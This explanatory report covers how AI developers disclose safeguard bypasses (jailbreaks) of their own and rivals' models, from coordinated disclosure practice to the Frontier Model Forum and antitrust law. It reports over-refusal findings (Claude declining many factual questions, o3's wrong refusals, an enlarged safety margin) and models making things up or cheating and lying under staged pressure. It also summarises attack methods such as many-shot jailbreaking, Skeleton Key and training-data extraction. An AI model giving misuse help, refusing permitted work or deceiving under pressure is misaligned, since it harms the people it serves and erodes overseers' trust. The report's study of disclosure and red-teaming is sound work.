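# How AI developers report bypasses of each other's safeguards, and what happens when a report reaches government

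## What a safeguard bypass is, and how software flaws are disclosed

In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an AI model Anthropic had released on June 9. On June 12 the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone. The controls lasted until June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, called the action the first US use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

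Ideas about who should hear of a bypass first and how long it should stay secret come largely from software security, where companies and researchers have handled reports of flaws for more than thirty years. The rules developed there fit AI models only partly.

### Safeguards and bypasses

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, and a large commercial model has several. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the user's requests and the model's answers and block whatever looks dangerous. Some classifiers also read the model's internal activity, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Access limits determine who may use a model at all. For instance, Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable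 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The developer also monitors past use for patterns of misuse, which is too late to block an answer but can identify a user who keeps asking for dangerous help. Anthropic relies on these layers in combination because none is perfect alone.

Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because many are "dual use". A defender who wants to fix a program looks for the same flaws as an attacker who wants to break into it. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Ransomware is prohibited. Writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is high-risk dual use, and Anthropic aims to block that too, although professional testers do it routinely. Scanning publicly accessible systems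 is low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign. Because a classifier can miss harmful requests as well as block harmless ones, Anthropic sets it to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the "safety margin". The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that the extra refusals would annoy people.

A bypass, which most of the field calls a jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor bypass usually reaches only into the safety margin, where the classifier has failed but the model's help is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of them. CNAS bases its definition on the prompt instead, and calls a bypass universal if the same added text works on many different requests, possibly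 in unrelated fields. One early bypass of ChatGPT was universal in this sense because it worked for cyberattacks, weapons and sexual content.

These definitions leave a lot of room for disagreement. A bypass that unlocks all of a model's hacking skill and nothing else is universal by Anthropic's wording, but CNAS would grade it below one that also worked in other fields. The danger of a bypass also depends on the model's capability as well as the bypass's breadth. An attack usually takes several steps, and a broad bypass is more likely to help with all of them. But a universal bypass of a weak model may yield nothing beyond what a search engine offers, while a narrow bypass of a very capable model could give an attacker serious help with one task.

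### Coordinated disclosure in software

Publishing a software flaw as soon as it is found warns users, but it also helps attackers exploit the flaw before a fix exists. Keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a compromise in which the finder tells the software's maker first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, defines CVD as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while the flaw is being fixed.

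The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the product. The report summarizes the flaw and often includes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. The vendor should answer within two or three business days, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The vendor's staff then check whether the report is correct, judge how serious the flaw is and decide how soon to deal with it.

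The finder and the vendor keep the flaw secret while they write and test a fix, a period called the embargo. A careful vendor also looks for similar flaws and asks the finder to check that the fix works. The flaw is then made public in an advisory, which gives the affected versions, the cause and the remedy, and in an entry in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw its own identifier. Users remain exposed until they install the update, and anyone can now read about the flaw.

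The embargo has often lasted 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, did much to make that figure familiar. Willis (2025) described the team's rule as "90+30": the vendor had 90 days to fix a flaw, and a vendor who met the deadline got another 30 for users to update. Software security has begun to abandon the 90-day figure, which matters to anyone considering applying the 90-day embargo to AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, called the timeline "clearly insufficient" now that AI models help people find and exploit flaws. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year, and attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).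 In the same week, Anthropic, which also reports flaws in other people's software, announced a cut to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

A longer embargo is not necessarily safer. Other people may find the flaw independently, as CISA points out, and each additional party who knows about it makes a leak more likely.

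A finder and a vendor sometimes need a coordinator, a neutral body that receives the report, passes it to every affected vendor and arranges publication. CERT/CC has done this since 1988. It recommends using a coordinator when many vendors are involved, when the finder and vendor are in dispute, or when major infrastructure is at risk. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) stress that a coordinator also keeps any single vendor from suppressing a finding indefinitely, because no single vendor owns it.

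In a bug bounty, the vendor pays people who report flaws, which gives skilled outsiders a reason to look for flaws and a reason not to sell what they find to others. Some bounties require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). CISA advises vendors against blanket NDAs, arguing that openness builds trust with customers and researchers.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a shared way to state how severe a software flaw is. It estimates the flaw's potential technical impact and the likelihood that somebody will exploit it, so a hospital and a bank can read the same advisory and each assess its own risk. CISA recommends separate methods for deciding which flaws to address first. Safeguard bypasses had no agreed equivalent of CVSS in June 2026. Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in July 2026.

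### Where the comparison with software fails

Anthropic took coordinated disclosure as its model early on. Its short policy statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, called for a process through which developers would tell each other about significant risks and their remedies, and the company was then piloting one with other laboratories. The existing system for disclosing software flaws had little experience with machine learning. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) reports that the CVE catalogue then held two entries for machine-learning systems.

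Software flaws and safeguard bypasses differ most in how completely they can be fixed. A programmer can usually eliminate a software flaw by correcting the faulty line. A model has no such line to correct, because its refusals are learned from examples, as is a classifier's detection of dangerous content. According to CNAS, both approximate a boundary from data, and since no approximation is exact, some prompts will always fall on the wrong side. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, but developers can make bypasses rarer and harder to find. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a defence that had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack without a universal bypass. Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found one in GPT-5.5 in six hours. The two results involve different companies' models, so they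 don't show a change over time, but they do suggest that one good result guarantees little.

Anthropic responded to the Amazon finding with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, whereas a software patch is usually expected to fix a flaw in every case.

People disagree about how much this matters for disclosure. Google has kept bypasses out of its disclosure programme, arguing that the repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of bypasses from a few examples. The June case partly supports them, because Anthropic had a block within about two and a half weeks, but it covered one specific technique rather than a class. Bypasses are also easier to fix than software flaws in one respect. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can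 change the classifier there without users having to install anything. This doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. So an embargo on a bypass can be short, but it lasts until the block is good enough, and somebody has to decide when that is.

Blocking a bypass can also affect legitimate users. A good software patch removes the flaw and leaves the program's legitimate functions alone, but Anthropic says its new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Each bypass closed this way may cause a few more legitimate requests to be flagged. That gives a developer a respectable reason to leave a minor bypass open, though outsiders would find it hard to tell that decision from neglect.

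A bypass may also work on several companies' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve systems for reporting flaws and consulted 49 experts, and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even where their models could plausibly have the same weakness. The finder must therefore notify each company separately. (Longpre and colleagues call flaws shared across companies' models "universal", which is confusing because a bypass can work on every company's model and still unlock only one behaviour.) Software products can also share a flaw when they contain the same faulty component, but a vendor can look up whether its product contains that component, while an AI developer generally has to test the bypass on its own models. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) warned early that it would be difficult to identify the affected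 systems, though it described developing mitigations as the key difference from ordinary software.

To show that a bypass works, the finder has to include evidence of what the model produced. Barton-Cooper once reported a universal bypass to xAI, the developer now called SpaceXAI, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Weapon instructions stay dangerous after the developer fixes the model, whereas a software exploit loses most of its value once everyone has the patch. The evidence therefore needs protection long after the embargo ends. Possessing or submitting some kinds of evidence may also be illegal. Longpre and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children, real or synthetic, and found that few reporting systems offer any guidance on this.

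Finally, the two fields measure severity differently. A broken password check is a defect in the code even if it protects nothing worth stealing. A model that answers a forbidden question is performing its normal function, so the severity of the bypass depends on whether the answer is correct and whether the person could have got it elsewhere, perhaps from a weaker model without a bypass. As other models improve, an answer that alarms experts one year may be commonplace the next. Severity also depends on where the model is in use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI took up the software comparison in UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, one question they left open was how to judge severity without knowing the deployment context.

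### Whom a finder can tell

A finder can widen the circle later but can never shrink it, so the order of telling matters.

The developer is the natural first place to report a bypass, because it can change the safeguards. But the developer may do nothing, or the finder may end up barred from discussing the bypass. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI received only an automated reply. Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for bypasses that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but both require participants to sign NDAs, and Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose even resolved bypasses without its consent. The developer also decides how severe the finding is, and has an interest in rating it low.

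Telling other developers about a bypass lets them test their own models and share countermeasures. But developers are also competitors, and any developer that shares a weakness in its own product gives a rival a working attack on it. If the finder is a developer, the company it tells may question its motive. A finder bound by a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to tell other developers at all.

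A coordinator can reach every affected company at once and has no product to protect. But involving one means more people know about the flaw, which raises the risk of a leak. The established coordinators developed around software flaws, and Longpre and colleagues judge that AI reporting does not yet make full use of them.

A government can test the claim independently and warn those who need to know. It also has powers that no company or coordinator has, and once officials know, the finder no longer controls what happens next. Amazon's report on Fable 5 reached a government that, in CNAS's view, had no institutionalised process for assessing a bypass, and it led to an export-control order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, feared that the order would discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

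Publication is the quickest way to inform users, and it puts pressure on a developer that has ignored a private report. It also gives bad actors a guide to the flaw before anyone has fixed it, a risk that *To Err is AI* (2024) sets against the benefit to users. Even so, the 2021 paper on managing vulnerabilities described publication without notice as common among academics who study attacks on machine learning. These academics are under pressure to share results quickly. According to Longpre and colleagues, many bypasses still go straight onto social media, partly because the people who find them cannot work out where else to send them.

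## Developers who warned or tested one another, 2023 to 2025

By 2023, researchers at AI companies were finding weaknesses in rivals' models, and in the best-documented cases they told the rival before they published. They had no agreed procedure for doing so. Anthropic announced that year that it was piloting a disclosure process with other laboratories. It noted that the White House commitments, voluntary promises AI companies had made in 2023, stressed the need for such a process. The company acknowledged that good practice was still unclear and promised to share what it learned with governments and other laboratories. Its statement names no partner or deadline, and doesn't show whether any later warning went through the pilot.

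Four warnings from 2023 and 2024 show how developers handled such findings. They are now historical, because the models involved are several generations old. Two concern leaked training data and leaked model parameters rather than models giving dangerous help, so they are precedents only for the process of handling a finding.

### Leaked training data and parameters

On July 11, 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities found a way to make OpenAI's ChatGPT repeat passages of the text it had learned from, which can include private information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) reports that they recovered more than ten thousand passages with about $200 of queries. They matched the output against nine terabytes of public web text to confirm that the passages came from training data. ChatGPT had previously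 appeared to memorize almost nothing, and the team suspected that its training as a chat assistant had only hidden the memorization.

The team told OpenAI on August 30, gave it the 90 days that were standard for software flaws, and published in November as the period ran out. They had found the flaw seven weeks before reporting it, but did not understand at first what they had found. In early August several other researchers came across the same behaviour, and at least one described it on Twitter, but none realized that the model was reproducing its training data. Part of the weakness was therefore already public when the embargo began, and the embargo mainly kept its significance secret.

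It is less clear what OpenAI did during the 90 days. Nasr and colleagues wrote that they believed it was now safe to publish, but they didn't name a fix in their disclosure statement. They also informed the makers of the other models they had studied, including LLaMA and Falcon. An embargo does less to protect those two models because anyone can download them.

A largely overlapping group then showed that anyone with ordinary paid access could recover some of a commercial model's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they recovered only the layer's width, which is a clue to the size of the whole model, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost under $2,000. They saw no immediate practical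 consequence of somebody learning this layer, but they were worried that outsiders could get any parameters at all.

This team involved OpenAI much earlier. It obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting any parameters, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. It told every service it knew to be vulnerable, and also several that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. At OpenAI's request, the researchers left out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they published the figures for three models that OpenAI was retiring. OpenAI and Google changed the interfaces through which customers' software reaches their models, which made the attack impossible or more expensive. According to Carlini and colleagues, these defences were in place before the paper came out in March 2024. The paper's main text doesn't date the first notice, so the length of the embargo is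 uncertain.

The attack relied on features that some customers used for legitimate work, so here too every defence the team considered would limit that work.

Another group found the same weakness at about the same time. In both cases, then, outsiders independently found what the original finders were keeping quiet, which is the risk CISA gives as a reason for keeping embargoes short. Carlini and colleagues also concluded from this that if an attack is simple to identify, malicious people will probably find it whether or not anyone publishes, so publishing early at least helps developers protect later systems.

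Personal connections may have mattered as much as the procedure. Eight of the ten researchers on the ChatGPT paper also worked on the parameter paper. One of them, Eric Wallace, was at the University of California, Berkeley, for the first and at OpenAI, whose models were under attack, for the second. Nicholas Carlini, who was at Google DeepMind for both papers, had moved to Anthropic by 2025. A finder without such connections might have had more trouble getting OpenAI's permission, or even an answer.

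### Warnings to several companies at once

In April 2024, after briefing other developers, Anthropic published a bypass that exploits the very long prompts newer models accept. Anil, Durmus and colleagues describe it as a family of simple attacks in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), which they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The ChatGPT leak had been specific to one model, so there was little for OpenAI's competitors to fix. Long prompts, however, were a selling point across the industry, and a competitor warned early could test its own models before the public knew about the bypass. Anthropic's own models had the same weakness, and the company evidently thought the warning was worth the risk to its product.

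Microsoft's warning two months later covered more companies. The bypass, which Microsoft named Skeleton Key, made a model comply with almost any request. Microsoft tested it in April and May 2024, and it worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere, according to ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. Microsoft shared the findings with other AI providers and published them in June. Since testing began no earlier than April, the other companies had less than three months' notice, and possibly only a few weeks. Before publication, a Microsoft speaker had also briefly mentioned the technique, under the name Master Key, in a talk at the company's Build conference.

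Microsoft could act without waiting for the other companies because it also hosts AI models for customers of Azure, its cloud service. It used a filter called Prompt Shields to detect and block the attack on the models it manages there. A host can add safeguards that sit outside the model even when somebody else trained it. People who used the same models elsewhere had to rely on whatever the developer did.

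Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft announced what the companies they warned then changed. This is the main weakness of both cases as precedents, because a finder can easily say it has told everyone, but the public cannot tell whether the warning led to a fix. Of the four disclosures, only the one about parameters has a public account of what the other developers did.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

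The four earlier warnings all went one way, from the finder to other companies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic instead agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's already public models. Both published their results on August 27.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-5 had not yet been released (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models that would otherwise have blocked the test questions. The tests therefore mainly measured what the models had learned to refuse. A failure did not prove that an ordinary user, who would also face the external safeguards, could have got the same answer.

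OpenAI's main bypass test used 60 forbidden questions, each put in roughly 20 disguised forms. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and all four scored well above GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's staff then reviewed a large selection of the failures and concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini. The automated grader had marked many refusals as failures because they were not blunt enough, and it did this more often with Claude. The raw scores alone would have made Anthropic's models look weaker than they were, which is a good reason to have people check a finding about a competitor before anyone acts on it.

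Some failures were real, though. Both Claude models answered a few forbidden questions that OpenAI had not disguised, which OpenAI took to mean there might be gaps in what the models had learned to refuse.

In another test, the model was instructed to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer, and OpenAI tried to get it to reveal the answer. OpenAI published the most successful prompt in full, even though it had worked on all but one of the models. This was safe because the secret was only the solution to a school problem. Using a harmless secret lets a tester show the public exactly how a model's safeguards fail, which nobody could responsibly do with a request about weapons. But a model may protect a maths answer less reliably than a weapon recipe.

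The remaining tests mostly concerned reliability and honesty. On some factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before answering) declined far less often but made more things up. OpenAI also put the models through 13 staged situations, 100 times each, to see whether they would cheat or lie under pressure, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

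According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's results, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. They gave detailed help with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Some of the evidence came from an automated investigator that examined each model 50 times, in conversations of about 100 turns. The more cautious o3 wrongly refused in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

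The reasoning model o4-mini did well on OpenAI's test, which measured whether a disguised request could get past a refusal, but badly on Anthropic's, which measured whether the model would refuse in the first place. This only partly fits the general pattern. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies had found reasoning models resistant to bypasses and general chat models more open to misuse. A developer that ran only OpenAI's kind of test could easily have thought o4-mini safer than it was. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings broadly matched problems it was already working on.

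Both sets of tests were designed in ways that could skew the comparison between the companies' models. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, and then replayed the same prompts to Claude. This put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage and made the prompts likely to miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score the results, and most of its tests used a format that may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and suggested that independent bodies such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, could help standardize the tools for such tests.

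The two companies must have exchanged results before August 27, because OpenAI's report discusses what Anthropic had found. OpenAI's description of its method covers access and safeguards but not the exchange of drafts, so it is unclear whether either company could ask the other to correct or remove anything. Because OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August, it could answer several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in the new model rather than repairs to the models Anthropic had tested.

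### Who gives permission to test

On August 1, 2025, shortly before the results came out, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. It did so because engineers on another OpenAI team had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty, who called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering the models or using them to develop competing products.

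OpenAI described the same activity as ordinary testing. According to WIRED's reporting, summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, its engineers had connected Claude to their internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. The tests covered coding and creative writing, as well as how the models handled sexual images of children, self-harm and defamation. In a statement that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, called such comparisons "industry standard" and said Anthropic's decision to cut off access was disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

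Both descriptions may have been right. A developer that asks a rival's model about self-harm and records the answer learns something about the rival's safeguards, and also about how its own product should behave in order to compete. The questions would be the same for either purpose. The difference would be in how the developer uses the answers, which the company being tested can't easily see.

Anthropic tried to separate the two uses by promising that OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic decides where the line falls. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told Zeff that the cut-off had nothing to do with the joint tests, and Carlini, by now speaking for Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Both men's goodwill seems genuine, but an outside tester who depends on goodwill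 can lose access over a commercial dispute unrelated to safety.

The parameter work ran into a milder form of the same problem. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable to the attack, but Carlini and colleagues carried it out only on five OpenAI models, the only commercial models for which they could get advance permission. Permission therefore determined which company's weakness they could demonstrate and measure. It also came with a minor request to withhold a number. The team that found the ChatGPT flaw had reported it afterwards, on its own timetable.

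Asking first has benefits. OpenAI could confirm that the extracted figures were correct, which no outsider could have done, and in the 2025 exercise both companies could switch off safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. But a developer that fears an embarrassing result can refuse, or agree only to tests it expects to pass. A rival that finds a serious bypass while using a model in a way the terms forbid also has a reason not to report it, because the report would be evidence that it broke the terms.

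In August 2025, Zaremba and Carlini both hoped to repeat the exercise with newer models and more subjects, and to see other laboratories join in. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a further agreement, The Information reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The deal reached the contract-drafting stage before it collapsed, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. That same month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Such cooperation doesn't by itself give any of the three the right to test another's models.

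## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement and antitrust law

In 2023 and 2024, finders sent warnings through whatever contacts they had. In March 2025, six large American developers set up a standing channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed in July 2023. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes what they signed. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and confirmed that all six were party to the agreement.

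### What the members share

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A vulnerability is any weakness that compromises a model's safety, security or intended function, and bypasses are the Forum's first example. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, so members can share the identity of a likely attacker or the method of attack. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. A report about a serious bypass could contain all three kinds of information.

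The Forum deliberately limited the agreement's scope to information for managing major risks to national security and public safety, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A bypass that only made a chatbot write insults would probably fall outside that scope. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum's public descriptions of the agreement include no deadline for reporting or fixing a bypass.

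Only member firms may receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. For instance, a member that hears of a bypass may look for the same weakness in its own systems, strengthen its safeguards, write new tests or train a model to close a known safety gap. It may not use the report for general product improvement. This rule addresses the suspicion behind Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. The rule must be hard to enforce, though, because an engineer who has learned how a rival's safeguard works can't forget it when moving to other work.

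The exchanges are confidential. In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories", or collections of bypasses (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* is the fullest public account). A collection is more useful than a single example because a developer can test its models against it and train a classifier on it. The Forum also used the shared material to produce guidance and test questions for dual-use requests in cybersecurity and biology. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum said that sharing had also led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it gave no example.

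All of this evidence comes from the Forum, which has an incentive to describe its own project as a success. It has not disclosed how many bypasses members have shared, who reported them or how quickly anyone fixed them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish the extent of the sharing. The secrecy may partly explain why Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the private exchange works well or hardly happens.

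The evidence that the Forum can deliver a warning is somewhat better. Before the agreement existed, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member firms about several bypasses that Anthropic published. It doesn't name them, but they may include the long-prompt attack of April 2024, which Anthropic had briefed other developers about.

### Who stands outside

The six members do not include SpaceXAI, Mistral, Cohere, Nvidia or any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek. Skeleton Key, a bypass that Microsoft warned about in 2024, worked on models from six other companies. If Microsoft had sent its warning only through the Forum's channel, with the Forum's 2026 membership, the warning would have reached four of those companies but not Mistral or Cohere.

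In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. In July 2026 Nvidia launched another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). A finder who wants to warn everyone may therefore have to go through several groups.

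Governments are outside the agreement too, although many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. The Forum's brief distinguishes information sharing, which companies do continuously and by choice, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum recommends that joining a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report, because such a duty would make companies share less. That is probably true, but without the duty, officials could learn of a dangerous bypass after six companies already know about it.

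Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the government in June 2026, even though Amazon and Anthropic were both parties to the agreement and so had a private channel between them.

### OpenAI's policy on flaws in other people's products

OpenAI has a published policy for reporting flaws to other companies, but it covers software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced the policy in June 2025, after the company's AI systems had begun to find previously unknown flaws in other people's programs. Under the September 22, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI reports it privately to the vendor or to the volunteers who maintain the code.

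OpenAI deliberately left the timetable open because it expected AI to find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix. Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026 and shortened its own deadlines. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but it reserves the right to publish without it in cases such as when attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond. It may also take an unresolved finding to CISA or a similar body abroad.

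The policy does not mention bypasses of another developer's safeguards. Its scope includes discoveries from OpenAI's internal use of third-party "software and systems", a phrase that could be stretched to include a rival's model, but the rest of the text only makes sense for code. For example, a typical report gives the affected versions, and the sample impacts are crashes and memory corruption. The policy therefore seems to cover a flaw in Claude Code, which is a program, but not a prompt that got Claude to explain how to make a nerve agent.

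If OpenAI found such a prompt, it could tell Anthropic through the Forum, but neither the Forum's channel nor the software policy would apply if the prompt worked on a SpaceXAI model. Neither sets out when a developer should tell a government about a rival's bypass, although the policy includes the possibility of going to the authorities.

### When sharing between competitors is lawful

Because the Forum's members are competitors, their lawyers had to consider antitrust law before the engineers could exchange anything. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They normally judge exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against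 the benefits.

The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies exchange. A rival that reads a description of a bypass learns how a safeguard fails, but not what the developer will charge next year or when it will release its next model. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, largely for this reason.

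The antitrust risk arises when companies jointly decide what each would otherwise decide alone. If Amazon warns five rivals about a bypass and each chooses its own response, it would be hard to call that a restraint of trade. If the six instead agree that nobody will release a new model until all have blocked the bypass, they have jointly limited what customers can buy, even if their reason is good. An agreed maximum payment to outside researchers who find bypasses would look like price-fixing. Excluding a competitor from the channel to leave its product exposed could look like a boycott. The Forum's limits on what members may share and how they may use it help keep the exchange from leading to joint decisions of this kind.

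Attempts to copy models are a harder case. In adversarial distillation, somebody trains a new model on a stronger model's answers without permission. According to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post relaying an April 2026 Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways to detect such copying by Chinese companies. Meserole considers distillation a security threat because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation also takes business from the original developer, so cooperation against it protects revenue as well as the public. Meserole asked for legal guidance on distillation in particular.

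### The exemption for cyber-threat sharing

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing or the exchange of customer lists and competitive plans.

It is doubtful that a bypass report qualifies. The Act counts a method of defeating a security control as an indicator, but it defines a security control as something that protects an information system and its data from unauthorized interference. A model's refusal to describe a nerve agent protects the people whom the user might poison, and the developer's computers remain safe when the refusal fails. The 2023 attack that made ChatGPT reveal training data fits the Act better because private data leaked. A bypass that gets a model to help with hacking is somewhere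 in between, since the eventual target would be a computer system other than the developer's. Lawfare suggests that Congress could use the cybersecurity exemption as the model for a new law on AI safety cooperation. There would be little need for such a law if the existing exemption clearly covered that cooperation.

Companies also can't be sure the exemption will be in force when they need it. Congress set the Act to expire on September 30, 2025, and its protection has since depended on temporary extensions. A developer relying on the exemption would have to confirm that an extension covered the date of the exchange.

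### Does antitrust law actually deter sharing?

Several legal writers think that uncertainty about antitrust law does more damage than the law itself. Lawfare argues that the perception of risk alone can deter cautious companies from cooperating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes a similar case about joint testing and information sharing, and looks for ways to allow both while keeping the core of competition law. The International Center for Law & Economics points to the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, which covered only models already on the market. It cites the suggestion that antitrust worries may keep companies from testing unreleased ones.

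That example is weaker than it looks because a company has commercial reasons to hide an unreleased model from its main competitor, and would probably do so even without antitrust law. The wider argument is hard to test because it concerns projects that never happened. The Forum's members signed an agreement and exchanged bypasses under the law as it stood, but they first spent about a year with their lawyers defining the scope, so the law may have delayed them.

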